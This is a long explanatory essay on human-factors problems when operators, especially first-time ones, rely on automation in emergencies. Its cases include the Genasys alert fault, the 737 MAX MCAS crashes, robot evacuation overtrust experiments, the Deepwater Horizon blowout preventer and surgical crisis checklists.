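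The pilots at Harvey knew their drones, but an update makes some of that experience less useful because they learned on the old version. A first-time operator may be even worse off, since the screen may no longer match what a trainer showed them that morning. An agency has little time to test an update during a disaster, and if every drone receives it at once, there may be no unaffected drone to fall back on.

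These are good reasons to freeze software before a response and not update it until the response is over. Manufacturers would have to let agencies postpone even mandatory updates. The objection is that some faults are too dangerous to leave in place. After the false alert in Los Angeles, Genasys added safeguards within 48 hours, while the fires were still burning. A county that refused every change would have kept sending evacuation alerts through a program that might lose the target area again.

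The county had the state's warning centre send its phone alerts from 10 January, using a different program, while Genasys made and tested changes to Genasys ALERT. This let the county avoid using either the faulty version or an untested one. County staff returned to Genasys ALERT on 30 January. The state's staff presumably knew their own program, and the county still decided whom to warn and what to tell them.

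That suggests an agency should make an exception to an update freeze for an urgent fix to a serious known fault. It should try the fix on one machine or in a test system while something else does the job, then make sure every operator is told what has changed. If nothing else can do the job, the agency has to weigh the known fault against any the update might introduce, and the known fault may be easier to work around.

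Freezing also has a downside before a disaster, because an agency that waits a year goes without any improvement for that year. Genasys says its products cut the average time between an evacuation request and the alert from 40–60 minutes in earlier fires to 6 minutes. The McChrystal review found a smaller reduction, from 30–60 minutes to 20–30. The two may have timed different parts of the process, but even the smaller reduction would matter in a fast-moving fire.

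### The Boeing 737 MAX

Professional pilots can also encounter automation that nobody has told them about. Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make it handle like earlier 737s when the nose was unusually high. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal part of the tail, and it relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the pilots corrected the movement with switches on the control column, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

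In October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. MCAS, an automated flight-control function, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots were trained and experienced on the 737 but did not know about MCAS.

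Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the US aviation regulator's agreement, and pilots of the previous 737 could move to the new one without simulator training. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the crash that the lack of guidance in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond. The committee listed this among nine contributing factors, which also included the miscalibrated sensor and the design's dependence on it.

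A different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. They cut the power to the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. So a crew could recover without knowing about MCAS, but only if they recognised what the aircraft was doing while several alarms went off at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board noted in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the tail moving alone, without the other warnings a faulty sensor would set off.

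Knowing the remedy was not always enough either. Boeing had issued instructions on what to do before the second crash, that of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The crew cut the power to the tail motor as instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

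Regulators required changes to both the machine and the training. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once for each event, and can't move the tail farther than pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots also train for the fault in a simulator.

All three cases followed the same steps, although the hidden condition was a leftover setting in the first, lost data in the second and an undisclosed function in the third.

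| | Kilauea drone | Los Angeles alert | Lion Air 610 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden condition | Altitude limit from an earlier flight | Target area missing from the phone channel | MCAS responding to a false sensor reading |
| What the machine did | Hovered and took no pictures | Sent the alert to the whole county | Repeatedly pushed the nose down |
| What the operator expected | A climb to working height | An alert to the chosen zones | An aircraft that kept its nose where they set it |
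| What revealed the problem | The drone's behaviour | Phones across the county | The aircraft's behaviour, among several alarms |
| Time available to recover | Until the battery ran low | None for phones that already had the alert | Minutes |

### Why takeover is a weak safeguard

Designers often rely on a person to take over when the automation fails. This is a weak safeguard because the person has been watching or doing something else and needs time to understand the situation before acting.

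Researchers have mostly used driving simulators to measure how long people need to take back control from a machine. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take over a simulated car that was driving itself at 70 mph (113 km/h). There was no emergency, and the drivers could take as long as they liked. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which the car would have travelled about 60 to 800 m. Drivers can also take the wheel before they are fully in control. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

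These people were returning to a task they did all the time, whereas a first-time operator would be taking over one they had never learned. Pilots can also be slow to respond when they don't know what has happened. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS movement in a simulator, although federal guidance assumed four.

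People who want one operator to supervise several drones sometimes compare the job with air traffic control, a comparison Murphy calls a fallacy. They expect the drones to fly themselves and the operator to take over any that get into trouble. In a crisis, air traffic controllers advise a pilot who is already in the aircraft, can feel what it is doing and has different skills from theirs. They do not fly it themselves.

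The person supervising the drones would also have to take over as pilot of one of them. In her slides, Murphy asks whether the reader could make the switch in five to eight seconds. In that time a drone travelling at 10 m/s covers 50 to 80 m. The supervisor has to change from a map of several drones to the view from one camera, remember the controls and work out what that drone was doing, while the others continue unsupervised. Murphy concludes that it is unrealistic to assume the person will manage, and that the machine's intelligence has to improve instead.

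The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that a supervisor without the skill to do the job would not know what to look for and would be of no use in a takeover. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) revisits her argument.

The machine can also make takeover harder by masking a growing problem. An autopilot may compensate for ice on a wing with stronger and stronger corrections while the aircraft seems to fly normally. When the autopilot reaches its limit and disengages, the crew receives an aircraft that is already hard to control. Woods and Sarter point out that a human co-pilot would have mentioned the extra effort much earlier. They also criticise designs that offer only full automation or full manual control, because the person then loses all the software's help at the worst moment.

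Takeover sometimes works. The crew on the day before the Lion Air crash managed it, and the staff in Los Angeles stopped their alert in under three minutes. In both cases the operators had a simple way to stop the unwanted action, and the remaining task was one they already knew how to do. Designers can provide that for a first-time operator, but they cannot give someone a pilot's skills at the moment of failure.

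### What the machine should do instead

An operator needs enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act. If N, U and A are the times these steps take, the machine has to remain safe by itself for a period S such that

S ≥ N + U + A

Suppose a hovering drone has six minutes of battery to spare. Its pilot takes 30 seconds to notice that it has stopped climbing, four minutes to find the old altitude limit, and one minute to change it, which leaves only 30 seconds. If a message explains the problem and the pilot understands it in 15 seconds, the four-minute search is unnecessary and the total falls to a minute and 45 seconds. These figures are invented, but they show that designers can improve safety by shortening the operator's search and by giving the machine a safer way to wait.

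Displaying the machine's current mode shortens the search if the operator can understand it. The Flight Safety Foundation advises that pilots should be able to answer three questions at any time: what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing it, and what they planned for it to do next. A display for a first-time operator could answer them in ordinary words, such as "Mapping the east side as planned. Returning to land in 4 minutes." Murphy similarly wants autonomous systems to show what they are doing and how likely they are to succeed, though not necessarily how they are doing it.

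Woods and Sarter recommend emphasising changes, especially those about to happen, so that the operator has warning. The machine should also show when it is close to its limits. For example, a drone that needs nearly all its power to hold position in the wind should display this before it starts to drift. But a display that reports everything is no better than one that reports nothing, because operators learn to ignore it or waste attention on it when they are busiest. Woods and Sarter therefore prefer warnings that become stronger in stages to a single alarm, which often sounds too early or too late. They offer no formula for how much the machine should report, so designers would have to test this with the people who will use it.

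When a machine rejects or can't complete a command, it should display the reason and the setting responsible, as in the Kilauea message. It should also check for conflicts before it acts. Genasys ALERT now warns users when an alert is about to go to the whole county. This is a good safeguard because it works whatever made the outline disappear, which matters when nobody can reproduce the fault. But it depends on the operator reading the warning, and staff would soon click past it if it appeared for many routine alerts.

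The last requirement is a fallback, a state that the machine enters by itself when it can't continue and that is safe without immediate action from anyone. Stopping is the obvious choice for many machines, but it can be dangerous. In the near collision after Hurricane Michael, the squad that noticed the danger changed altitude to avoid it. If its drone had stopped and hovered instead, it would have stayed at the other drone's altitude. A drone that stops in the path of a rescue helicopter is a worse hazard because, according to Murphy, pilots of crewed aircraft cannot see small drones even when they look for them.

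Alert software has the same difficulty. If it had withheld the Kenneth Fire message when the target area disappeared, it would have avoided alarming 10 million people, but those near the fire would have had no warning. A better fallback would be to hold the message, sound an alarm and prompt the operator to choose immediately between sending the area again and alerting the whole county. The software might also have recovered the area by itself, since Genasys says the area was correct on the other channels.

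The right fallback for a drone depends on where it is flying. Descending may be sensible near helicopters but would destroy the drone over lava, and climbing may be best among power lines. The designer can't know the site in advance, and a first-time operator should not have to work out a fallback during a fault. Someone who knows both the drone and the site should choose it before take-off, and a quick reference card could remind the operator of it. But that choice would be stored as a setting and could still be in force at the next disaster, as the altitude limit was at Kilauea. The software should therefore show the fallback before every flight and require the operator to confirm it.

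## Trusting a machine with no track record

Even when a display clearly shows what a drone is about to do, its operator has to decide whether to let it. A first-time operator can't base that decision on how the drone has performed before, as someone who knows the machine could.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. The paper distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a robot's automatic driving but steer by hand because switching it on takes too long.

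Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches its reliability at that task in those conditions. People may rely on a system where it is not good enough (overreliance) or refuse to rely on it where it is (underreliance), which Parasuraman and Riley called misuse and disuse in 1997. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

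A person can also judge a machine correctly in general but misjudge what it is doing now. Lee and See therefore say that people should adjust their trust to each function and to current conditions. An operator might trust a drone to hold its position but not to recognise people, and should trust its camera less once smoke covers the scene.

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that support trust: how well the machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers made it for. A first-time operator has seen little of its performance and may not understand how it works. That leaves its purpose, which a name or label may suggest, and its reputation among colleagues, but neither gives the operator a failure rate.

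### When relying on the machine makes sense

Let p be the chance that the machine fails at the task, L the cost if it does, and D the expected cost of doing without it. Relying on the machine makes sense if

p × L < D

The highest acceptable failure rate is therefore D/L.

Suppose a robot can drive itself through a damaged building, but the search team loses 60 minutes if it gets stuck. Driving by hand loses the team an average of 3 minutes with an expert and 15 with a first-time operator, counting slower progress and the operator's mistakes. With these invented figures, the expert should let the robot drive itself only if it gets stuck on fewer than 5% of runs (3/60), while the beginner should let it do so at any rate below 25% (15/60).

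If the robot actually gets stuck on 10% of runs, letting it drive itself takes 6 minutes on average, so the expert is right to switch self-driving off and the beginner is right to leave it on. Whether someone relies too much on a machine depends partly on how well they could manage without it.

Applying the rule requires measuring both harms on the same scale, which is difficult when one is a delay and the other a death. The rule also compares averages, and an agency may reasonably refuse a small chance of catastrophe even if the machine does better on average. The harm from a failure also depends on whether anyone notices it. A robot that gets stuck wastes an hour, but if software overlooks a survivor, that person may die because nobody searches the room again. Operators can often reduce this harm by relying on the machine only in part, for example by letting it drive while they check the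 pictures themselves.

### What an hour of practice can show

A first-time operator might hope to learn p by trying the machine out. If it fails on a share p of runs, and one run does not affect the next, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Time needed at six minutes a run | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
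|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 minutes | 95% |
| 5 | 30 minutes | 45% |
| 10 | 1 hour | 26% |
| 30 | 3 hours | 10% |
| 100 | 10 hours | 3% |
| 300 | 30 hours | 1% |

After an hour of runs without getting stuck, the robot might still get stuck on slightly more than 25% of its runs, the limit for beginners. Showing that it meets the expert's limit of 5% would take 59 clean runs, or almost six hours. If the robot gets stuck once in ten runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 39%.

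The bound is a cautious figure rather than a best guess. Someone who initially considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would expect a rate of 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs, or about 8% after ten. This expected rate suits the rule better than the bound does, because the rule compares average losses, and at 8% the beginner would be justified in letting the robot drive. But the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. A manufacturer's or another agency's record of a thousand runs in similar buildings would be a much better starting point.

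Beginners may also count a failed run as a success. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes pilot tests in which people followed a simulated robot through a maze. When the robot circled an obstacle, people needed several laps to realise that it had failed. When it searched everywhere except where the exit was, some followed it for more than 15 minutes. Others watched it run into a wall repeatedly without understanding that it was stuck.

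An accurate count of successful runs may still come from the wrong conditions. A hundred clean runs in clear air reveal almost nothing about whether a robot will get lost in smoke, and ten runs on one route don't show how it would handle ten different routes. Murphy's slides describe a similar problem with software for searching aerial photographs. After floods on the Blanco River in Texas in 2015, 21 people were missing along five miles (8 km) of river, and volunteers' drones collected far more detailed pictures than people could easily examine. Murphy reports that the software did not work when the season and vegetation were different.

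### The emergency guide robot

One well-known experiment suggests that people in a fire may ignore a machine's failure even when they have just seen it. For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire in a real building to find out whether people would follow a robot. Georgia Tech's account of the study, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), reports that 42 volunteers took part, most of them college students. They did not know that the experiment involved an emergency. Each received $10, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers.

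The volunteers followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it. In the main experiment, the robot took 13 people to the room efficiently. It led another 13 into the wrong room first and went round in a circle twice.

In the conference room, the volunteers closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway they had come through and set off a smoke alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had red lights on and was pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had entered through.

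All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it make mistakes.

The researchers then tested 16 more people in three follow-up conditions. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In the other two, five people met an immobilised robot and six received plainly wrong directions during the emergency. Only these obvious errors during the emergency made people question the robot. Even when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, most people did not leave the way they had come in, and some headed for the room. Across all conditions, 95% of the volunteers either followed the robot or stood beside it.

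According to Wagner's slides, the volunteers concentrated on the robot and few noticed the exit sign. The researchers suggest that the volunteers may have treated the robot as an authority figure. This fits Lee and See's account, since the robot's label suggested that it was made for exactly this situation.

### How much the experiment proves

The small sample limits the main result less than it might seem to. The formula for practice runs also applies to people. If more than 11% of such volunteers would have refused to follow the robot, the chance of all 26 following it would have been less than 5%. For the 13 who had seen it go wrong, the threshold is 21% rather than 11%. The follow-up groups of five or six people are too small to show how often each kind of failure deters people from following the robot.

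A more serious doubt is whether the volunteers thought they were in danger. They gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their reported confusion changed noticeably. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers suggested other reasons for following the robot. The volunteers may have known they were safe, been polite, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. Young students may also trust technology more than other people do.

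Following the robot may also not have been a mistake. The exit at the back was real, and there was smoke in the hallway participants had come through. A robot that is bad at finding a conference room might still lead people to the fire exit. Heading for a blocked, dark room is much clearer evidence of overreliance, but only six people faced that choice.

One experiment partly addresses the objection about politeness towards researchers, because the students in it did not know they were being studied. Wagner's slides summarise the experiment, in which Booth and colleagues had a robot ask students to let it through a secure door. The students had recently received a security warning. When the robot had an excuse for coming in, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 students said they had thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. There was no emergency,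 so the experiment does not show how people behave in one.

Computer simulations have produced very different results. In the 2017 study, Robinette and colleagues asked people online to find their way out of two virtual mazes and let them choose before each whether to use a robot guide. Reported trust fell by 53% after the robot performed poorly in the first maze, and whether people said they trusted the robot closely matched whether they chose to use it in the second.

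*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may make people trust a faulty robot more, perhaps because they shift responsibility to it. But the low realism scores make it doubtful that the volunteers in the smoky building felt much danger. The choice was also different, because people in the mazes had to stop and decide whether they wanted the robot, whereas in the building it was already at the door, pointing to an exit.

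People may also follow a crowd instead of a robot. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) report that when a simulated robot had already made mistakes and a crowd was running the other way, 78% of people followed the crowd and only 12% followed the robot. A physical robot built by another team also persuaded only about 12% of people, according to Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021). The 2016 result therefore can't be a general rate at which people obey robots in emergencies.

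The matter is hard to settle because a convincing fake emergency may cause a dangerous panic, while an unconvincing one produces doubtful data (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*). Wagner's group has continued with both physical and virtual tests. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023) describes trials in which nearly 70 people heard an unexpected smoke alarm and could either follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit or leave the way they had come. The researchers recorded how quickly people responded and how closely they followed the robot, in order to build more realistic simulations.

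Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023), try to rule out that people follow a robot only because they think they have to. Participants first explore a virtual university building, where the robot reminds them that they can go anywhere and leave by any exit. In a second building, the robot gets lost twice before a gunman attacks. It then recommends hiding, and later tries to lead them to a distant exit near the gunman, past closer exits that other people have used to escape. In a comparison condition, the robot switches itself off when the attack begins, so the researchers can see what people do without its advice. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants take the attack seriously and behave much as people did in the earlier physical experiments. Wagner also worked on this study, so most of this evidence comes from a single network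 of collaborators.

None of these people were operators. Robinette and colleagues point out that an evacuee can follow a robot or ignore it but cannot take control of it. An operator has a stop button and may also have a screen full of information and a crew to ask. The experiments therefore suggest that a first-time operator could rely too much on a machine that has recently failed, but they don't show how often that would happen.

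### Autonomy switched off at Fukushima

Some disaster operators have apparently switched autonomy off. A 2015 slide by Murphy is headed "Operators Turned Off Autonomy At Fukushima", and her 2019 slides on robots in difficult surroundings make the same point about disaster operators in general. The claim comes from these slides, which do not identify the machine or the function, or give the operators' reasons.

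The 2015 talk is mainly about small drones, so the slide may refer to the drone that inspected the reactor buildings, but it could equally refer to a ground robot. The operators' identity is also uncertain. One robot there had jet-lagged operators, who presumably came from abroad and may have been experts, unlike the TEPCO employees who learned to drive the PackBots. If the jet-lagged operators turned off the autonomy, the case involves experienced operators at an unfamiliar site.

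Nobody can tell whether turning the function off was underreliance without knowing what it did. Suppose it kept a drone away from walls but also stopped the drone from getting close enough to inspect damage. The operators would have been right to turn it off for the inspection, as long as they could fly safely by hand. A first-time operator who copied them might crash. Murphy says in the 2019 slides that autonomy should help in such surroundings, but not if it is unreliable or unpredictable.

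### Stating error rates for the present conditions

Murphy wants autonomous systems to show how often they are likely to miss a target or raise a false alarm. But even accurate error rates can mislead people when targets are rare.

Suppose software checks 10,000 drone pictures, ten of which show a missing person. It recognises 95% of the people and wrongly marks 2% of the empty pictures. It will find nine or ten people and raise about 200 false alarms, so only one alarm in 22 is real. For about 40% of operators, the first 20 alarms would all be false, and some operators would probably turn the software off. Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because the people who set an alarm's sensitivity overlook how rare the real event is.

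Turning this software off would usually be a mistake. At ten seconds a picture, an operator could check all the alarms in about 35 minutes, while checking every picture would take almost 28 hours. The operator would need to know in advance that about one alarm in 22 will be real and that the software misses one person in 20. An operator told only that the software is "98% accurate" would have a roughly correct figure but would not be prepared for 20 false alarms in a row.

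The rates should also come from conditions like the present ones, which is difficult when a disaster differs from earlier ones. This problem arose with the AI assessments of damaged buildings that responders received after the hurricanes of 2024. If nobody has tested the software in the present conditions, it may be most useful to tell the operator where it has been tested, such as "summer, open ground, no smoke". The operator could then compare those conditions with what they see around them.

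### Showing the machine's confidence

A confidence display gives a separate figure for each decision, such as 90% for one possible survivor and 40% for another. It could help an operator adjust to changing conditions, which an overall error rate cannot do. But the figures have to be accurate, meaning that about nine in ten sightings marked 90% should turn out to be people.

In the example of the self-driving robot, the beginner should let it drive whenever its chance of success is above 75%. If the display shows 90% in smoke but the real chance is only 60%, letting the robot drive loses an average of 24 minutes (40% of 60), compared with 15 by hand. Without the display, the beginner might have hesitated because of the smoke, so an inaccurate figure could make overreliance worse. Before an emergency, someone should compare the displayed figures with actual results, including those in bad conditions.

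Operators also have to act on a low figure when they see one. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias, in which people defer to a system even when they have evidence against it. Someone who has stopped checking may not react to a red 40% on the screen. The display might work better if a low figure also made the robot stop and wait for a decision, provided stopping is safe.

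### Demonstrating a failure

A trainer could let the operator see the machine fail before the emergency. The 2016 evacuation experiment in effect tested this. Half of the volunteers in the main group saw the robot get lost, and they followed it anyway. But in the online mazes, poor performance sharply reduced trust. The maze robot failed at the same task people would later need it for, whereas the robot in the building got lost on the way to a conference room, and people later relied on it to find an exit.

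The demonstration should therefore include a failure at the job the operator will rely on the machine to do. If a robot will search smoky rooms, trainers should show it getting lost in artificial smoke, not just bumping into a chair in a car park. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes a set-up that trainers could copy. People playing firefighters explored a space with two unfamiliar robots, calling one over when they needed it for a task. For half of the participants, communications failed for three minutes midway through.

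People may also trust a robot because of how it behaved in an unrelated task. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), people and a robot took turns examining cubes in an outdoor search. The robot then recommended answers to reasoning problems, and participants were not told whether it was right. The subtitle summarizes the result as "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong". People may therefore trust an attentive robot more than its answers justify, and a friendly introduction during training could have the same effect.

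A demonstration can also make operators trust the robot too little. If the robot fails once in ten staged runs, an operator may expect it to fail on 10% of real ones, even if the true rate is 1%. The trainer should say how common the failure is, and let the operator practise noticing it and taking over.

### Explaining why the operator should rely on it

Explanations can make people follow a robot more often without making the robot more reliable. Nayyar and colleagues tested this online with 240 people, two of whom they later excluded. A simulated robot led each person to a meeting room by an obviously roundabout route. An emergency then began, and the robot pointed to one exit while a crowd ran toward another that was equally far away. Each group saw a different message inviting them to follow the robot. The comparison group, which saw no message, came from an earlier experiment in the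 same simulation.

| What the robot's message contained | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| An invitation, with no reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | About 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The last two messages raised the share significantly compared with no message (p = 0.013 and p = 0.00035). The empty reason, that it was a robot, did not raise it significantly, so the experiment does not establish that a meaningless explanation works. But the most persuasive reason was also hardly informative, because neither exit was closer. Nayyar and colleagues warn that explanations may lead people to trust robots too much.

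A longer message did not persuade more people to follow the robot. In a second experiment with 120 people, 39% followed it after a long, detailed message and 42% after a short one, which was not a significant difference. Those who saw the long message took about 7.5 seconds longer to get out, in a simulation where leaving usually took about half a minute.

An apology or a promise to do better can restore people's trust in a robot that has failed, even though neither shows that the fault is fixed. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) tested apologies, promises and reasons to follow the robot in a simulated office evacuation. These messages restored trust if people saw them when choosing an exit, but not if they saw them straight after the mistake. In Wagner's slides, trust was 23% with an early message and 70% with a late one.

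A designer could easily mistake persuasion for good calibration. If an explanation raises the share of people who follow a robot from 12% to 44% regardless of whether the robot is right, it helps when the directions are good but does harm when they are bad. A proper test would have the robot give some people good directions and others bad ones, then compare how often each group followed it. A useful explanation should widen the gap between the groups. Nayyar and colleagues could not measure this gap because both exits in their simulation were equally good.

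## Instructions, labels and drawings for people with no time

People may act on written information whether or not it is right, just as they may with a robot's explanation. An operator with no experience of a machine has little else to go on, and in an emergency even experts may have to rely on a label or drawing. Expert crews at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill lost days because a port on the seabed did not operate the part it was supposed to.

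### The blowout preventer on the seabed

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. BP was leasing the rig from its owner, Transocean. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves 16 m tall, stood on top of the well, 1,500 m below the sea surface. Five of the valves were rams, pairs of steel blocks that hydraulic pressure pushes together across the well. A pipe ram seals the space around the drill pipe but leaves the pipe intact. Only the blind shear ram could cut the pipe and close the well completely.

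The rig's crew could not shut the well from the surface, so ROV crews tried to do it on the seabed, starting at about 6 pm the next day. They used the ROV to plug a probe called a hot stab into a port on the stack, then pumped hydraulic fluid to a ram, bypassing the stack's control system. The driver had to rely on labels and drawings to know which ram a port would close.

In 2004, Transocean had turned the lowest pipe ram into a test ram at BP's request. A test ram holds back pressure from above so that a crew can test the rest of the stack, but it cannot stop oil coming from below. The chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that an oversight, probably during that work, had left a pipe ram's port connected to the test ram. Det Norske Veritas' *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (2011), commissioned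 by the US government, identifies the port as the one for closing the middle pipe ram.

BP asked Transocean for drawings after the accident, but they did not match the equipment on the seabed, according to a statement from a May 2010 congressional hearing reproduced in emptywheel's *A More Revealing BP Hearing* (2010). *Stopping the Spill*, a draft paper by the commission's staff, adds that Transocean had not properly recorded the change to the equipment.

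Estimates of the lost time differ because they measure different things. The hearing statement mentions one day of work on the wrong ram, and the chief counsel counts two. The commission's staff write that it took nearly ten days for a Transocean representative to realise the mistake and tell the engineers. The crews discovered it on 3 May, 12 days after the first attempt, but they had paused for two of those days and spent much of the time on other rams.

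Nothing suggests that the drivers lacked skill. When the stack leaked, one ROV pumped in fluid containing green dye while another looked for the leak, and the crews then made repairs with hand tools. They also cut a rod to trigger the blind shear ram, succeeding on the third attempt. They knew their vehicles, but the job was new to them and the equipment did not match the documents.

Routine checks had not caught the error either. ROVs had inspected the stack almost daily during drilling, and the rig's crew had tested the hot stab system before lowering the stack to the seabed. The *BP Blowout Preventer Testing Memo* (2010) describes such a test, in which someone plugs a stab into the panel and operates the functions. This would expose a wrong connection only if the tester used the misconnected port and watched which ram moved, and it is unclear whether anyone did. The memo also warns that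 pumps at the surface may deliver fluid at a different rate from an ROV's pump on the seabed. In the emergency, some of the ROV pumps failed and others were too slow to build pressure against a leak.

The mistake also made the crews doubt everything else they had been told about the stack. Harry Thierens, who led BP's work on it, wrote in his notes that he had "lost all faith in this BOP [blowout preventer] stack plumbing." After finding one wrong connection, a careful engineer has to check the others, which takes time.

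### Would a correct drawing have stopped the oil?

A correct drawing would have saved the ROV crews work, but it probably would not have stopped the spill. When engineers raised the stack that September, they found the upper pipe ram closed. No ROV could have closed it, so the rig's crew had probably done so before they left. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2014 that the crew had most likely closed the middle pipe ram too, at about 9:47 pm on the night of the explosion. So even with a correct connection, the ROV crews might have spent two days trying to close a ram that was already shut.

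Pipe rams also could not stop the oil coming up inside the drill pipe. Only the blind shear ram could do that, but the pipe had buckled towards one side of the well, and part of it got trapped between the ram's blocks and held them apart. Det Norske Veritas thinks this probably happened on 22 April, when an ROV triggered the ram. The CSB thinks an automatic system had closed the ram on the night of the explosion, puncturing the pipe and restarting a flow that the pipe rams had briefly stopped. Neither organisation blames the misconnected port.

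After finding the mistake, the crews tried the pipe rams again on 5 May and failed. This is weaker evidence, because oil and sand had been wearing down the stack for two weeks. The commission's staff thought the delays had made the stack harder to close, but they wrote before the forensic examination was finished.

An indicator showing the position of each ram might have helped the crews more. On 27 April they pumped fluid to the blind shear ram and the pressure held, so the ram was either fully closed or blocked, but they had no direct way to tell which. In May, engineers had to use gamma rays to see that it had at least partly closed. Det Norske Veritas recommended that the industry provide a way to confirm the position of such parts in an emergency.

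### Describing the machine as it is now

The drawings failed because they did not match the stack on the seabed after nine years of use and modification. An emergency document has to describe the individual unit as it is now, not the model as the manufacturer sold it. It should therefore carry the unit's serial number, the date of the last change, and the date someone last checked the document against the machine.

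A unit can differ from a correct drawing by accident, so updating the drawing after each planned change isn't enough. The blowout preventer had two electronic control units, called pods, that were supposed to close the blind shear ram automatically. When investigators compared one pod's wiring with the manufacturer's drawings, they found wires missing, broken, disconnected or in the wrong place. According to the CSB, these faults had drained a battery and disabled the pod. In the other pod, someone had wired a valve so that its two coils worked against each other. The CSB thinks the valve probably opened anyway, because another flat battery had disabled one of the coils.

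No one could have learned this from the paperwork. The only reliable check is to operate each function and watch what moves, ideally with someone who did not do the wiring. If nobody has checked, the document should include a note. One reading "connection not checked since the 2004 conversion" would have given the ROV crews a reason to trace the hose first.

Transocean's *Macondo Well Incident* (2011) has separate appendices on the blowout preventer's modifications, maintenance, testing and leaks. The responders needed the main points of those appendices 14 months before the report was published.

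A software update can also make a printed card out of date. The card for an AI system should give the software version it was written for, and the start screen should show the version that is running. If the two differ, the operator knows that the card may be wrong, though not which part of it.

### What crisis checklists can do

A document that matches the machine must also help someone under pressure. The best-known evidence that it can comes from a 2013 trial by Arriaga and colleagues in simulated operating rooms, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that 17 teams from three hospitals took part in 106 simulated crises. Each team had anaesthesia staff, nurses and surgical technologists, and someone played the surgeon. The teams handled half of their crises with a set of checklists and half from memory, in random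 order.

The crises included a severe allergic reaction, an air bubble in the bloodstream, and heavy bleeding followed by ventricular fibrillation, according to NEJM Clinician. These are fairly common in a large hospital but rare for any one clinician, so the participants were experts in their ordinary work but had little practice with these emergencies.

The teams missed 6% of the lifesaving steps when they used checklists and 23% when they worked from memory. If a crisis has ten such steps, each equally easy to miss and independent of the others, a team working from memory would complete all ten about 7% of the time (0.77¹⁰), and a team with a checklist would do so 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰). Real steps are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small omissions add up. Every team did better with the checklists, and 97% of participants would want the checklists used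 if they were the patient.

Other trials give mixed results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* summarises two more simulations and notes that researchers have mainly studied crisis checklists this way because real crises are rare and unpredictable. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* instead describes emergencies staged in working primary-care clinics.

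| Where the staged emergency took place | Without a checklist | With a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated operating room | 23% of lifesaving steps missed | 6% missed |
| Simulated surgical ward | 33% of critical steps missed | 10% missed |
| Simulated intensive care unit | 7 key items done | 9 key items done |
| Working primary-care clinics | No significant difference | No significant difference |

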